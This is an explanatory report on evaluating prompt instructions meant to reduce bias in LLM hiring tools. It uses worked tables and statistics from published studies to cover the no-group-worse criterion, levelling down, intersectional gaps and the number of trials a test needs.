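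Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, compare all available classifiers with one another instead of with a baseline. One classifier *dominates* another if it is at least as good for every group and strictly better for at least one. The classifiers that no other dominates form the *Pareto front*. Choosing from the front avoids what Martinez and colleagues call unnecessary harm, since any further gain for one group would make another group worse off. They pick the classifier on the front whose worst-served group has the lowest error.

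Their theory concerns errors, but it carries over to selection rates if a higher rate is better for the candidate. Suppose an employer is choosing between its baseline prompt and four added instructions:

| Prompt | Group A | Group B | On the Pareto front? | No group worse than baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20% | 40% | no | – |
| P | 25% | 70% | yes | yes |
| Q | 30% | 45% | yes | yes |
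| R | 35% | 38% | yes | no |
| S | 18% | 18% | no | no |

P and Q both dominate the baseline, and every other prompt dominates S. R is the best choice under the maximin rule because its lowest group rate, 35%, is higher than that of any other prompt. But R fails the no-group-worse criterion because group B would lose 2 points, even though group A would gain 15. P and Q both meet the criterion, which gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

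Martinez and colleagues also prove that a classifier with equal error for all groups is never better for any group than the minimax classifier their rule picks. If all groups have the same error rate, that rate is also the worst one. The minimax classifier's worst error rate is no higher, so no group does worse under it. Policymakers who insist on equal error can still get it by making results worse for the better-served groups, and Martinez and colleagues leave that decision to them.

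Their method assumes that discrimination has not affected the classifier's training data. This may be reasonable when the data are biopsy results, but it is much less so when they are an employer's past hiring decisions.

### The objection to levelling down

The best argument for the no-group-worse criterion is that it rules out Case 2, where closing a gap helps nobody. Philosophers call this *levelling down*. Derek Parfit discussed it as an objection to the view that inequality is bad in itself, in a lecture published as *Equality or Priority?* (Parfit, 1991). *Why Levelling Down could be Worse for Prioritarianism than for Egalitarianism* (Persson, 2008) summarises the objection as the claim that it is absurd for a change to be in one way for the better if it only takes well-being from people who are better off.

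Most egalitarians reply that equality is only one of the things they value. They can say that levelling down makes the outcome worse overall, since the loss of well-being outweighs the gain in equality. Parfit (2012) argues that this reply is not enough, because a theory can also be implausible in what it counts as a reason, and these egalitarians still count levelling down as an improvement in one respect.

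Others reject the objection's assumption that nothing can be better in any way unless it is better for someone. For instance, one might think it bad that a cheat does as well as everyone else, even if the cheating harmed no one. *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* is one of several works that defend equality against Parfit's argument.

This dispute matters less to an employer than it seems. Few people on either side would choose 18% and 18% over 20% and 40% if the change achieved only equality. But complaints about biased hiring tools are seldom about inequality itself. In a talk published by the University of Oxford (2011), Persson explained that Parfit did not aim the objection at people who condemn inequality because it is unjust. Someone who objects to a model treating identical résumés differently could say that the model has at least stopped doing so at 18% each.

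Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, show that levelling down is also a practical problem. Parity requires equal rates but doesn't specify the rate, so 0% or 100% for everyone would satisfy it. Developers therefore usually look for the most accurate classifier that makes the rates equal. Changing the least certain decisions loses the least accuracy, so this classifier turns some doubtful rejections into acceptances in the group with the lower rate, and some doubtful acceptances into rejections in the other. Raising only the lower group's rate would mean overturning more certain decisions, which would reduce accuracy further.

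To check this, Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard example code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In both, the gap closed partly because one group's results got worse. They also point out that researchers usually report only the gap, so readers can't tell which group's results got worse.

A report on a prompt can hide losses in the same way, even though the person writing the prompt is not solving this kind of optimisation problem. With the legal reminder, for example, Karvonen and Marks's edit to Mistral Small 24B narrowed the racial gap only by lowering the interview rate for Black candidates. The no-group-worse criterion would have flagged this result because it requires testers to check each group's rate.

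The criterion can also be applied without knowing which candidates deserved an interview. It stops an employer from improving the overall result by making a small subgroup worse off, which parity between disabled and non-disabled candidates would not prevent. An employer can also more easily defend a change that leaves no group worse off.

Levelling down can also harm the people it is supposed to help. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of Jackson, Mississippi, which was ordered to desegregate its public pools and closed all of them instead. Black and White residents were then equally unable to use a city pool, and the city had made clear that it preferred this to integration.

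### Why should the baseline count?

All of these advantages depend on a group's baseline rate being worth protecting. The baseline is only the rate that a particular model produced with a particular prompt. If that model was biased, the favoured group's rate includes an advantage the group isn't entitled to.

If the two groups' résumés in Case 3 are identical apart from the group signal, merit cannot explain why B's rate is 50% and A's is 40%. An instruction that gives both groups 45% removes this unjustified difference but fails the criterion because B loses 5 points. The reverse change, from 45% for both groups to 40% for A and 50% for B, would also fail because A would lose 5 points. The criterion therefore favours the starting rates, whether or not they are fair.

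The disability experiment raises a similar problem. The customised GPT gave the disability résumés 22 more first places than GPT-4 had, all taken from the control. If the test protects both sides from losses, no instruction that changes the totals in a forced choice can pass. But in Glazko and colleagues' view, the control should never have come first, so a test that counted its losses as harm would have penalised the instruction for correcting errors.

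A tester can also easily manipulate the result by choosing a different baseline. Suppose a hiring tool invites 40% of group A and 50% of group B under the employer's usual prompt, and 30% and 35% under a stricter one. An instruction that leads to rates of 38% and 45% fails against the usual prompt but passes against the stricter one. For a deployment decision, the only sensible baseline is the prompt the employer would otherwise use, and the employer should settle on it before running the test.

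Mittelstadt and colleagues criticise levelling down but accept that it can be justified if it removes an entrenched advantage. They give the example of American colleges that have long spent far more on prestigious men's sports than on women's. Few colleges could afford to fund every programme at that level, so they may have to cut some spending to reach a standard that does not have male privilege built in. They think this argument fits scarce goods much better than cancer screening, where an accurate diagnosis for one patient takes nothing away from another. Interviews are usually scarce, so hiring is closer to the sports example.

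An employer could keep the criterion but treat a loss as a reason to investigate rather than as a failure. It would then have to show that the group had lost only an unfair advantage. This is hard because a paired test shows that two rates should be equal, but not what they should be. In Case 3, if the right rate for these candidates is 50%, the model was undervaluing group A, and group B has lost 5 points for no good reason. If the right rate is 40%, the model was overvaluing B and now overvalues both groups. To tell which is true, the employer needs outside evidence, such as pairs of candidates with a known right answer or a written standard for who should get an interview.

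Another option is to replace the baseline with a floor. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose *minimum rate constraints*, under which every group must reach at least a stated rate. Lowering one group's rate does not help another group reach the floor, so the rule does not encourage leveling down. With a floor of 45%, the result in Case 3 passes but its baseline fails. With a floor of 30%, Case 1 fails because group A reaches only 25%.

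On a standard set of income data, Mittelstadt and colleagues used this method to raise women's rate of favourable decisions to the men's rate without lowering the men's. Overall accuracy fell somewhat. Someone also has to choose the minimum rate, and Mittelstadt and colleagues regard that as a moral decision that can't be derived from a formula.

A tester could also compare the instruction with a baseline other than the existing prompt, such as equal rates, which Zafar and colleagues chose, or the record of the recruiters whom the tool replaced. The recruiters' record shows whether the tool has made things worse for real applicants, but it may reflect the same discrimination that the employer is trying to remove.

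The criterion is still useful despite the objection to its baseline, because an employer needs to know about a large fall in one group's rate, whatever the explanation. But neither passing nor failing the test can show whether an instruction is fair, since both the starting point and the result may be biased.

### Better on which output?

A group can gain on one output of a hiring model while losing on another. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* describes a test of this on older models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, with 120 résumés from 24 fields. In separate requests, the researchers asked each model to rate a candidate's qualifications, make a hiring decision and name a pay offer. Overall, the models were 14.46% more likely to hire women than men with identical résumés and rated women as better qualified, but most offered women less money.

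Combining the outputs into one figure would hide this. Suppose a model offers jobs to 50% of men at an average salary of $80,000. If women are 14.46% more likely to get an offer and their pay is 3% lower, 57.2% of them get offers averaging $77,600. Averaged over all applicants, that is $40,000 per man and about $44,400 per woman. Women are ahead on the combined measure, but a woman who takes the job still earns $2,400 less on average. An instruction that equalised pay by lowering men's offers would leave her pay unchanged. One that raised women's pay but cut their job offers would pass the test on pay and fail it on hiring.

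In the same experiment, asking the models for reasons reduced the overall likelihood of hiring by 15% when names indicated gender and by 26% when pronouns did. When the prompt also contained a statement about diversity, equity and inclusion, the request for reasons reduced hiring by 40% and 34%, respectively. Each gender had the same number of names, so the overall rate could fall only if at least one gender's rate fell. The request for reasons therefore failed the no-group-worse criterion on hiring, regardless of its effect on the gap between men and women.

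The researchers' measure of bias could not detect such a loss. For two groups, it is essentially 1 − p, where p is the p-value from a statistical test of the difference between them (the probability of a difference at least that large if the groups had the same rate). Suppose a model hires 60% of 200 women and 50% of 200 men. The p-value is about 0.04, so the bias score is 0.96. If a new prompt halves both rates, to 30% and 25%, the p-value rises to about 0.26 and the score falls to 0.74. The lower score counts as a reduction in bias, even though half as many people are hired and the ratio between the groups is the same.

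Keita and colleagues provide data on pay itself. They gave each of five models two roles. The "regular recruiter" worked under time pressure and had no training in reducing bias. The "senior HR expert" had more experience, used a standard method for setting salaries and had received ethics or fairness training. The second role is the kind of text an employer might add in the hope of fairer results, although it changes several things at once and so is not a pure example of an added instruction.

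The table shows how average salary estimates changed from the recruiter to the expert when the models considered the whole profile. Keita and colleagues report the overall change and the change in the gap between men and women. The figures for each sex follow from those two, assuming that men and women count equally in the average.

| Model | Change in average salary | Change in men's lead over women | Women (approx.) | Men (approx.) |
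|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +$2,930 | −$321 | +$3,100 | +$2,800 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −$310 | −$144 | −$200 | −$400 |
| DeepSeek | +$3,970 | −$161 | +$4,100 | +$3,900 |
| Llama | +$6,960 | +$704 | +$6,600 | +$7,300 |
| Mistral | −$9,310 | +$270 | −$9,400 | −$9,200 |

The expert role did best in GPT-3.5 and worst in Llama if judged by the gap alone, though only the change in GPT-3.5's gap was statistically significant. Llama easily passes the test that neither sex loses, because both sexes' estimates rose by thousands of dollars. GPT-4o-mini fails it because both sexes' estimates fell, even though its gap narrowed as men's fell slightly more. Mistral had by far the largest loss, which reporting only the gap would have hidden completely. Some of Mistral's change may be unrelated to the role, because a large share of its expert-role answers came from a separate run on different equipment.

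Even for a single output, whether a gap has narrowed can depend on how it is measured. Keita and colleagues also measured how often the male version of a résumé got the higher salary, ignoring the size of the difference. For Llama, the expert role brought this figure closer to an even split, although the average gap in dollars grew. This can happen when a few large differences raise the average even though the male version gets the higher salary less often. When the researchers told Mistral to focus on the name, or on the name and pronouns, the average gap in dollars narrowed but the split became less even.

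For some outputs, it isn't obvious which direction is better. In Keita and colleagues' lists of suitable jobs, the first title was managerial 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points more often for men. That disadvantages women who want to manage people, but not necessarily specialists who don't. The written recommendations used more words suggesting warmth for women and more suggesting assertiveness for men, mostly because the models repeated wording that the researchers had put into the résumés. Whether a warmer description helps a candidate depends on the job and the reader.

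The no-group-worse criterion only makes sense for outputs that all candidates would want more of. Interview invitations qualify, and salary offers mostly do, although a high figure could count against a candidate if the employer treats it as what it would cost to hire them. An employer that uses several such outputs would have to choose them before seeing any results and apply the criterion to each. Otherwise it could probably find at least one on which every group had gained.

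## Unequal gains among groups that all pass the test

An added instruction can meet the no-group-worse criterion and still help some groups far more than others, as in the disability experiment. The table repeats that experiment's counts of first places out of ten and adds each résumé's gain and its shortfall from ten. Glazko and colleagues treat ten out of ten as the right result because every marked résumé had four more honours than the control.

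| Marked résumé | Baseline | With instruction | Gain | Missing at baseline | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Depression | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Autism | 0 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| Blind | 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Deaf | 1 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Cerebral Palsy | 2 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| **Total** | **15** | **37** | **22** | **45** | **23** |

If the comparison covers only these six résumés and leaves out the control, all six pass, including the Depression résumé, which gained nothing. (With ten trials each, some of the differences in the table may be chance.)

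### Average, spread and shortfall

The average rises from 2.5 first places to 6.2, so the instruction helped overall, but the average doesn't show which résumés benefited. If five of the résumés had come first six times each and the sixth had come first seven times, the total would still be 37 and all six would still pass.

The average also counts every condition equally, although some are much more common than others. Suppose half of an employer's disabled applicants have résumés like the Depression one, and the other five types make up 10% each. The average first-place rate would then rise from 23% to 45%, instead of from 25% to 62%.

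The *range*, which is the highest count minus the lowest, widens from 5 to 8. The *standard deviation*, roughly the typical distance from the average, rises from about 1.9 to 3.0. By both measures, the six résumés got less even treatment with the instruction than without it.

However, a spread can be narrow because every group does badly. A model that ranked every marked résumé last would have a spread of zero, and GPT-4's baseline counts were low enough to leave little room for differences. With the instruction, the standard deviation fell relative to the average, from 0.76 to 0.49. The lowest count also rose, from 0 for Autism to 2 for Depression, so a maximin rule would favour the instruction. The wider spread is a reason to look at the individual counts, but it doesn't show that the instruction made anything worse.

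The shortfall in first places is more informative. Across the six résumés, it was 45 at baseline and 23 with the instruction. The remaining errors were much more concentrated on Depression and Autism, which accounted for 18 of the 45 (40%) and 15 of the 23 (65%).

The résumés started with different shortfalls, so equal gains would be the wrong goal. A perfect instruction would have given the Blind résumé five more first places and the Autism résumé ten. The actual instruction removed all of the shortfall for Disability, 89% for Deaf, 60% for Blind, 38% for Cerebral Palsy, 30% for Autism and none for Depression.

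If the four honours don't count as qualifications, each résumé should come first about five times. The Disability, Deaf and Blind résumés now come first more often than that, the Cerebral Palsy résumé comes first exactly five times, and only the Autism and Depression résumés still come first less often. So these two do worst whichever target the tester uses.

In their Singapore study, Tan and colleagues measured the differences between groups separately from the shortfall from the ideal result. When models scored résumés one at a time, several showed only small differences but were far from the ideal. Reporting only the differences would have made those models look better than they were.

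### Testing with the word "disability"

The résumé that mentioned only "disability" did best with the instruction and tied for best without it. The five résumés that named a condition came first in 10 of 50 trials (20%) at baseline and 27 of 50 (54%) with the instruction. A tester who had used only the "disability" résumé would have seen rates of 50% and 100%, and so would have underestimated the original bias and missed all 23 remaining errors.

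One plausible but untested reason is the wording of the instruction, which repeatedly mentions disability and disabled people but never names deafness, autism or any other specific condition. The Disability résumé uses the same general word in its award, scholarship, panel and student association, so the model could connect the two without knowing which conditions count as disabilities.

The same caution applies to results from other studies that use a general label. The prompt in Kamruzzaman and Kim's disclosure experiment defined disability with a long list that included celiac disease, migraine, blindness and schizophrenia, so the results cannot show which of these conditions counted against candidates.

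### Possible reasons for the pattern

Glazko and colleagues do not think the Depression result was a coincidence. They suggest that stigma played a part, writing that it is especially strong for depression and other mental health conditions. If a model's training text contains stronger negative associations with these conditions, a short instruction might do less to overcome them. But at baseline the Depression résumé came first more often than the Autism and Deaf résumés, and as often as the Cerebral Palsy one. For stigma to explain the result, it would have to make the ranking harder to change without having made it the worst at baseline.

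Evidence from outside hiring also complicates the stigma explanation. *AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) put 234 everyday questions to 21 models, along with nine versions of each question that mentioned a type of disability. For example, one question asked how parents can support children's education at home, and its disability version asked the same about children with vision impairments. The researchers counted how often the answer to the disability version scored at least 5% worse than the answer to the original.

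The answer's tone was worse for 67% of the questions about hearing impairments, the highest figure for any type, and for 44% of those about mental health, the lowest. Panda and colleagues suggest that models have learned to be cautious about mental health and so make fewer mistakes. The 44% may not indicate any bias, since answers to two different questions usually differ somewhat in tone, and either could be more negative. The questions also asked for advice, so the results may not carry over to ranking candidates, but they do suggest that models don't treat mental health worst in every setting.

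Another possible reason is that the instruction doesn't specify which conditions count as disabilities. A model might associate depression mainly with illness, so an instruction about disability justice would have less effect on that résumé. But the instruction doesn't mention deafness either, and the Deaf résumé gained the most.

The added honours may also have mattered. GPT-4 listed the Depression candidate's involvement in mental health advocacy as a drawback, and may have rated it less relevant to a research job than work with deaf students. Some of the named organisations may have been more familiar to GPT-4 than others.

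The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but a larger one could. A tester could run all six résumés with the original instruction, a version that lists the five conditions, and a text of similar length about something else. If the Depression résumé improved only with the list, the likely cause would be that the original instruction doesn't name depression. If it didn't improve even with the list, stigma or the wording of the honours would be more likely.

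### Candidates who belong to more than one group

Splitting disabled candidates by condition can still hide differences between, say, deaf women and deaf men. *Intersectionality* is the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's term for how disadvantages such as racism and sexism combine. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), her work from 1989 onwards showed that American law routinely failed Black women by treating race and gender separately. A fairness test that checks each category separately can fail in the same way, a problem computer scientists call *fairness gerrymandering*.

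In an invented example, an employer has 100 candidates in each of four combinations and tests an added instruction.

| Group | Baseline | With instruction | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-disabled men | 40% | 56% | +16 |
| Disabled men | 40% | 46% | +6 |
| Non-disabled women | 40% | 46% | +6 |
| Disabled women | 40% | 36% | −4 |
| All disabled candidates | 40% | 41% | +1 |
| All non-disabled candidates | 40% | 51% | +11 |
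| All women | 40% | 41% | +1 |
| All men | 40% | 51% | +11 |

The instruction passes the test for both disability and gender, since all four broad groups gain. But disabled women lose four interviews per 100 candidates. Disabled men's gains outweigh that loss in the total for disabled candidates, and non-disabled women's gains outweigh it in the total for women.

This can happen even if the model has no special bias against disabled women. With the instruction, disability lowers the interview rate by 10 points for both sexes, and being a woman lowers it by 10 points whether or not the applicant is disabled. The rate for disabled women is therefore 56 − 10 − 10 = 36%. An *interaction* exists only if a combination's rate differs from what the separate effects predict.

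Rahul (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, argues that many audits mistake the sum of two separate disadvantages for an interaction between them. These audits report intersectional bias whenever a combination of attributes leaves people worse off than either attribute alone, which can happen without any interaction. Rahul created 10,000 fictional Indian people with six identity attributes and tested 13 openly available models, comparing the effect of each combination with the sum of its attributes' separate effects. Some interactions remained, and the largest in every model was between gender identity and sexual orientation. A further test with matched people found an interaction between caste and class in all but one model.

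The distinction matters most for choosing a remedy. In the invented example, removing the separate disability and gender gaps would also help disabled women. If disability and gender also interacted, that effect could remain after both gaps had closed. In either case, checking the rate for disabled women would show that the no-group-worse criterion is not met for them.

### Combinations in real tests

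In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) report a model that passes on two categories but fails on their combinations. They gave several models about 10,000 real candidate-job pairs, with names and other personal details removed. Their prompt ended with a warning in capital letters not to judge candidates on race, gender, disability and other protected attributes. They counted a candidate as selected if the model's score reached the median.

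DeepSeek R1's lowest impact ratio was 0.850 between men and women and 0.809 between racial groups. Both are above 0.8, the usual American warning level for possible discrimination. For combinations of race and gender, the lowest ratio was 0.620.

Some drop was almost inevitable because a broad group's rate is an average of the rates of the smaller groups within it, so at least one of them must do as badly or worse. If the two disadvantages had multiplied, the ratio would have been 0.850 × 0.809, or 0.69. That is within the actual figure's margin of error of 0.084, so the result doesn't establish an interaction, but it does show that a poor ratio can occur alongside two acceptable ones.

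The candidates were real people with different qualifications, so the ratios may also reflect differences in merit. The experiment had no baseline without the warning. Anzenberg and colleagues work for Eightfold, whose hiring model did better in the comparison, with a lowest combined ratio of 0.906.

Sometimes the broad comparison points in the wrong direction. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, put different names on the same résumés and had three matching models compare them with job descriptions in nine occupations. That gave 27 tests for each pair of groups. Men's names did better than women's in 52% of the tests and worse in only 11%, which suggests that men were the group to worry about least. But Black men's names never did better than White men's, and they did better than Black women's in only 15% of tests. An instruction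 that aimed to help women could have left Black men, the worst-off combination, further behind. (These particular models rank by similarity, so they couldn't have followed one.)

Testing combinations of gender and race or ethnicity doesn't always reveal a different pattern from testing gender alone. In the salary experiment by Keita and colleagues, the male version of the résumé had the higher average estimate within all six racial and ethnic groups. A test of gender alone would have shown the right direction of the gender gap for each group, though perhaps not the right size.

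Kamruzzaman and Kim's results suggest that a tester cannot assume this for disability. In one experiment, two candidates of different races applied for the same job, and either both disclosed a disability or neither profile mentioned one. Gemma chose Hispanic candidates most often when the profiles didn't mention disability and White candidates most often when both candidates disclosed one. The same disclosure made GPT-4o-mini and Mistral choose Black candidates more often. Since the two candidates always matched on disability disclosure, it should not have affected the choice between them.

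*Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026), a larger benchmark, added more identity details to existing fairness tests, producing 479,066 items, and ran them on ten models. In the tests with a right answer, the extra details likewise led to new errors on some items and removed errors on others, even where the overall score hardly changed. The models' ranking also depended on the combination of attributes.

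None of these studies compares an added instruction with a baseline for disabled candidates of different races and genders. CREATE, the University of Washington's accessibility research centre, plans a similar study. Its *Bias in AI-Enhanced Hiring Systems* describes a randomised simulation that will test how race, gender and disability interact and how well methods for reducing bias work. CREATE then plans to build a tool that estimates bias and suggests changes to applicants' documents, and to study the tool's effects on disabled job seekers over time. The grant runs from 2024 to 2029.

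### Disability, gender and caste in hiring conversations

*ABLEIST* (Phutane, Jung and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed study of disability in combination with other identities, had six models write conversations between two hiring managers about a candidate. The candidates were blind, were autistic or had cerebral palsy, and some profiles also gave a gender, a nationality or an Indian caste. The castes were Brahmin, historically associated with authority, and Dalit, historically confined to stigmatised work. Each model wrote five conversations for each of 47 profiles in each of two occupations, for a total of 2,820.

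The researchers defined eight kinds of harmful remark, and a version of GPT-5 labelled the conversations after they had checked its labels against their own. At least one kind appeared in 99.7% of conversations about disabled candidates, compared with 43.3% when the profile listed no disability or other identity. Several kinds were already so common for disabled candidates that adding gender or caste could hardly increase them. Phutane and colleagues therefore concentrated on three others:

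- *tokenism*, or valuing a candidate mainly for diversity
- *inspiration*, or admiring a candidate because of their identity
- *superhumanization*, or attributing extraordinary abilities to a candidate because of their identity

These remarks increased by 10% to 51% when the disabled candidate was also Dalit and a woman or transgender. Adding dominant identities, such as Brahmin or man, increased them by only 6% on average. Phutane and colleagues conclude that the harms are "not simply additive but compounded". To check this, the table compares the increase from adding both identities together with the sum of the increases from adding each one alone, all relative to candidates with only a disability.

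| Remark | Woman or transgender | Dalit | Sum of the two | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenism | +24% | +42% | +66% | +51% |
| Inspiration | +4% | −3% | +1% | +51% |
| Superhumanization | +8% | +20% | +28% | +10% |

Only the inspiration remarks increased by more than the sum of the separate effects; the other two measures increased by less. The study gives good evidence that these candidates face more such remarks than candidates with a disability alone, but only one of the three measures supports the stronger claim that the effects compound.

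The kind of remark also depended on the disability. Conversations about blind candidates contained more remarks that treated technology as a way to overcome the disability, while those about autistic candidates contained more claims of exceptional ability. An instruction that stopped one kind of remark might therefore do little to reduce the other.

Some models in the study suggested hiring disabled candidates from marginalised groups to meet diversity quotas. An instruction about inclusion might raise a group's selection rate by encouraging this reasoning, and a tester would see the higher rate as an improvement unless someone also read the explanations. The study did not test an instruction or measure whether candidates got the job. Its prompts listed each candidate's identities outright, which makes comments about those identities more likely than a normal résumé would.

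### Less disparity by age, more by gender

Instructions can also affect different protected categories in opposite directions. In *Can Fairness Be Prompted?*, Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026) had three models suggest five job titles for each of 300 people, based on jobs that person had applied for or held. The prompt referred to the person either neutrally, as "this user", or with a pronoun or a description such as "a college student" or "a senior citizen".

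The researchers tested three added instructions. The first gave the model the role of an unbiased recommender that does not discriminate. The second told it to reflect on possible biases and be fair to all groups. The third used similar wording but named the attribute, such as gender.

To measure fairness, they compared each group's list with the neutral one. One of their measures divides the number of job titles the two lists share by the number of distinct titles across both. If two lists of five share three titles, the similarity is 3 ÷ 7, or 0.43. The disparity is the highest group's average similarity minus the lowest group's. If the lists for "him" had an average similarity of 0.80 and those for "them" 0.62, with "her" in between, the gender disparity would be 0.18.

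| Model | Attribute | Baseline | Unbiased role | Reflect on bias | Name the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | gender | 0.061 | 0.167 | 0.173 | 0.180 |
| Gemma 2 | age | 0.571 | 0.366 | 0.467 | 0.360 |
| Llama 3.1 | gender | 0.077 | 0.158 | 0.121 | 0.027 |
| Llama 3.1 | age | 0.504 | 0.337 | 0.139 | 0.191 |
| Mistral | gender | 0.106 | 0.158 | 0.129 | 0.080 |
| Mistral | age | 0.354 | 0.370 | 0.286 | 0.293 |

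In Gemma 2, all three instructions reduced the age disparity but raised the gender disparity to almost three times its baseline. The same happened on the three other similarity measures. In Llama 3.1 and Mistral, the first two instructions also increased the gender disparity, but the third, which named the attribute, reduced it.

An employer that tested only age would have found all three instructions helpful in Gemma 2. Averaging the disparities for the two attributes would still have made two of the three look helpful, because age disparity started much higher. The fall in age disparity may not even have been the more valuable change, since a college student and a working professional may reasonably want different jobs, whereas a person's pronouns are no reason to suggest a different job.

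The measure also shares a weakness with the spread in the disability experiment. The disparity would be zero if every group's list became equally unlike the neutral one, so Rotar and colleagues also report the similarities themselves. In their separate test on news, naming gender in the instruction could overcorrect. When the prompt referred to the user as "her", the models recommended many more stories about women. An instruction that named depression or deafness might have a similar effect, so anyone testing one would need to check for it.

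### What to report for each group

A report on an added instruction should give each group's rate at baseline, its rate with the instruction, the change, the remaining shortfall and the number of trials behind each rate. The change alone can hide large differences between groups. The Blind and Autism résumés both gained three first places, but with the instruction the Blind résumé came first in eight trials out of ten and the Autism résumé in three. A group that stayed at ten out of ten would show the same zero change as the Depression résumé, which stayed at two.

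Measuring a shortfall requires a target, which depends on the test. The target is 100% when the marked résumé is clearly better, and 50% in a forced choice between equally good candidates. For interview decisions, a tester can base the target on a written standard for who should get an interview. Without such a standard, the report can give each group's difference from the group with the highest rate, but should call it a gap rather than a shortfall, because the highest rate may be too high. If a group ends up above the target, the report should include the amount, so that overcorrection in one group does not cancel out a shortfall in another.

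An overall average can accompany these figures but should not replace them. Glazko and colleagues similarly say that stigmatised and under-represented conditions need individual attention. A result for disabled candidates in general belongs in a separate row from the results for named conditions.

Few employers could test every combination. Five conditions, two sexes and six ethnic groups make 60 combinations, and each needs enough trials with and without the instruction. Before running any trials, a tester can choose the combinations that matter most for the job and its applicants, then list the ones left out. Without that list, a reader might assume that passes for disability and gender also cover disabled women.

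## How many trials it takes to show that no group is worse off

An *observed pass* means that no group's rate fell during the test, and a *true pass* means that no group's rate would fall over an unlimited number of trials. Luck can produce an observed pass without a true one, and often does when there are only ten trials per group.

### Which of the six gains could be luck

Glazko and colleagues compared the two tools with Fisher's exact test, which gives a p-value for each résumé's gain.

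The calculation is easiest to do by hand for the Disability résumé. It came first in five of ten trials at baseline and in all ten with the instruction, making 15 first places in 20 trials. If the instruction had no effect, those first places were equally likely to fall in any 15 of the 20 trials. There are 15,504 ways to choose 15 trials out of 20, and 252 of them include all ten trials with the instruction. The chance of a gain this large, which is the p-value, is therefore 252 ÷ 15,504, or 0.016.

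For most of the other résumés, the calculation also adds the chances of even larger gains.

| Marked résumé | First places out of ten | p-value | p-value × 6 (at most 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaf | 1 → 9 | 0.0005 | 0.003 |
| Disability | 5 → 10 | 0.016 | 0.098 |
| Autism | 0 → 3 | 0.105 | 0.63 |
| Blind | 5 → 8 | 0.175 | 1 |
| Cerebral Palsy | 2 → 5 | 0.175 | 1 |
| Depression | 2 → 2 | 0.71 | 1 |

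Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. With six tests, the chance of at least one significant result could be as high as 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%, even if the instruction did nothing. The *Bonferroni correction* accounts for this by multiplying each p-value by the number of tests, and only the Deaf résumé's gain remains significant after it. Holm's method, which is slightly less strict, gives the same result. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient, because it limits the expected share of findings that are false rather than the chance of any false finding. It would also keep the Disability result, whose p-value of 0.0163 is just under the limit of 0.0167.

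The evidence for the overall improvement is much stronger. If the instruction had no effect, first places would rise from 15 to 37 out of 60 in fewer than one in 10,000 experiments.

A high p-value doesn't show that the instruction failed, either. The Cerebral Palsy résumé started with two first places and would have needed seven for a significant result, or nine after the Bonferroni correction.

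The Depression résumé's score of two out of ten both times looks like no change, but the 95% confidence interval for the change is very wide:

0 ± 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 10 + 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 10) = 0 ± 0.35

The data are therefore compatible with a change of up to roughly 35 percentage points in either direction (34 by a method better suited to small samples). For example, the true rate could have risen from 10% to 40% or fallen from 40% to 10%.

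### How often luck decides the result

Suppose a marked résumé has a true first-place rate of 25%, and the instruction doesn't change it. With ten trials at baseline and ten with the instruction, the two counts of first places will be equal 20.5% of the time. Otherwise, each count is equally likely to be the higher one. The résumé passes if its count with the instruction is equal or higher, which happens 20.5% + 79.5% ÷ 2 = 60.3% of the time. If six such résumés vary independently, the chance that all of them pass is 0.603⁶, or 4.8%.

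The table compares this with two other instructions. One raises every résumé's true pass rate from 25% to 40%. The other raises five résumés' rates to 100% but lowers the sixth's from 25% to 15%.

| True effect | Chance that one résumé passes | Chance that all six pass |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 60% | 5% |
| All six rise from 25% to 40% | 83% | 34% |
| Five rise sharply, one falls from 25% to 15% | 39% for the one that falls | 39% |

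So with ten trials, the instruction that harms one group is more likely to pass than the one that helps all six. In the disability experiment, none of the six counts fell, which would be unusual if the instruction had done nothing. But this could easily happen if the instruction had helped most of the résumés and harmed one.

Noise also tends to make the lowest of several results look bad. If an instruction has no effect and all six true rates stay at 25%, the résumé with the worst result will still appear to lose about 25 points on average.

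More trials make it easier to recognise an instruction that helps every group, but they make an instruction that changes nothing less likely to pass, even though it leaves no group worse off. As ties become rarer, the chance that any one group passes falls towards 50%, and the chance that all six pass falls towards 1.6%.

### Choosing a loss small enough to ignore

No experiment can rule out a tiny fall in a group's rate. Medical researchers have the same problem when they want to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. They choose a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest loss that they agree in advance to treat as negligible. If d is the true change in a group's selection rate and Δ is the margin, the test compares two statements:

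- The group loses at least the margin: d ≤ −Δ.
- The group loses less than the margin, or gains: d > −Δ.

The tester starts by assuming that the group is worse off by at least Δ. The group passes only if the whole confidence interval for d lies above −Δ. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) sets out the same rule for drugs.

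A tester who runs too few trials can easily report "no significant loss" from an ordinary test for harm, but in a non-inferiority test the group fails because its interval is too wide. The Depression résumé shows no significant loss, but its interval reaches down to −35 points, far beyond a margin of 5, so it fails the non-inferiority test.

A group can also pass despite a real loss. If the interval runs from −4 to −1 points, the group is almost certainly worse off, but by less than 5 points. The FDA guidance includes a case like this, and a tester who finds one should report both the pass and the loss.

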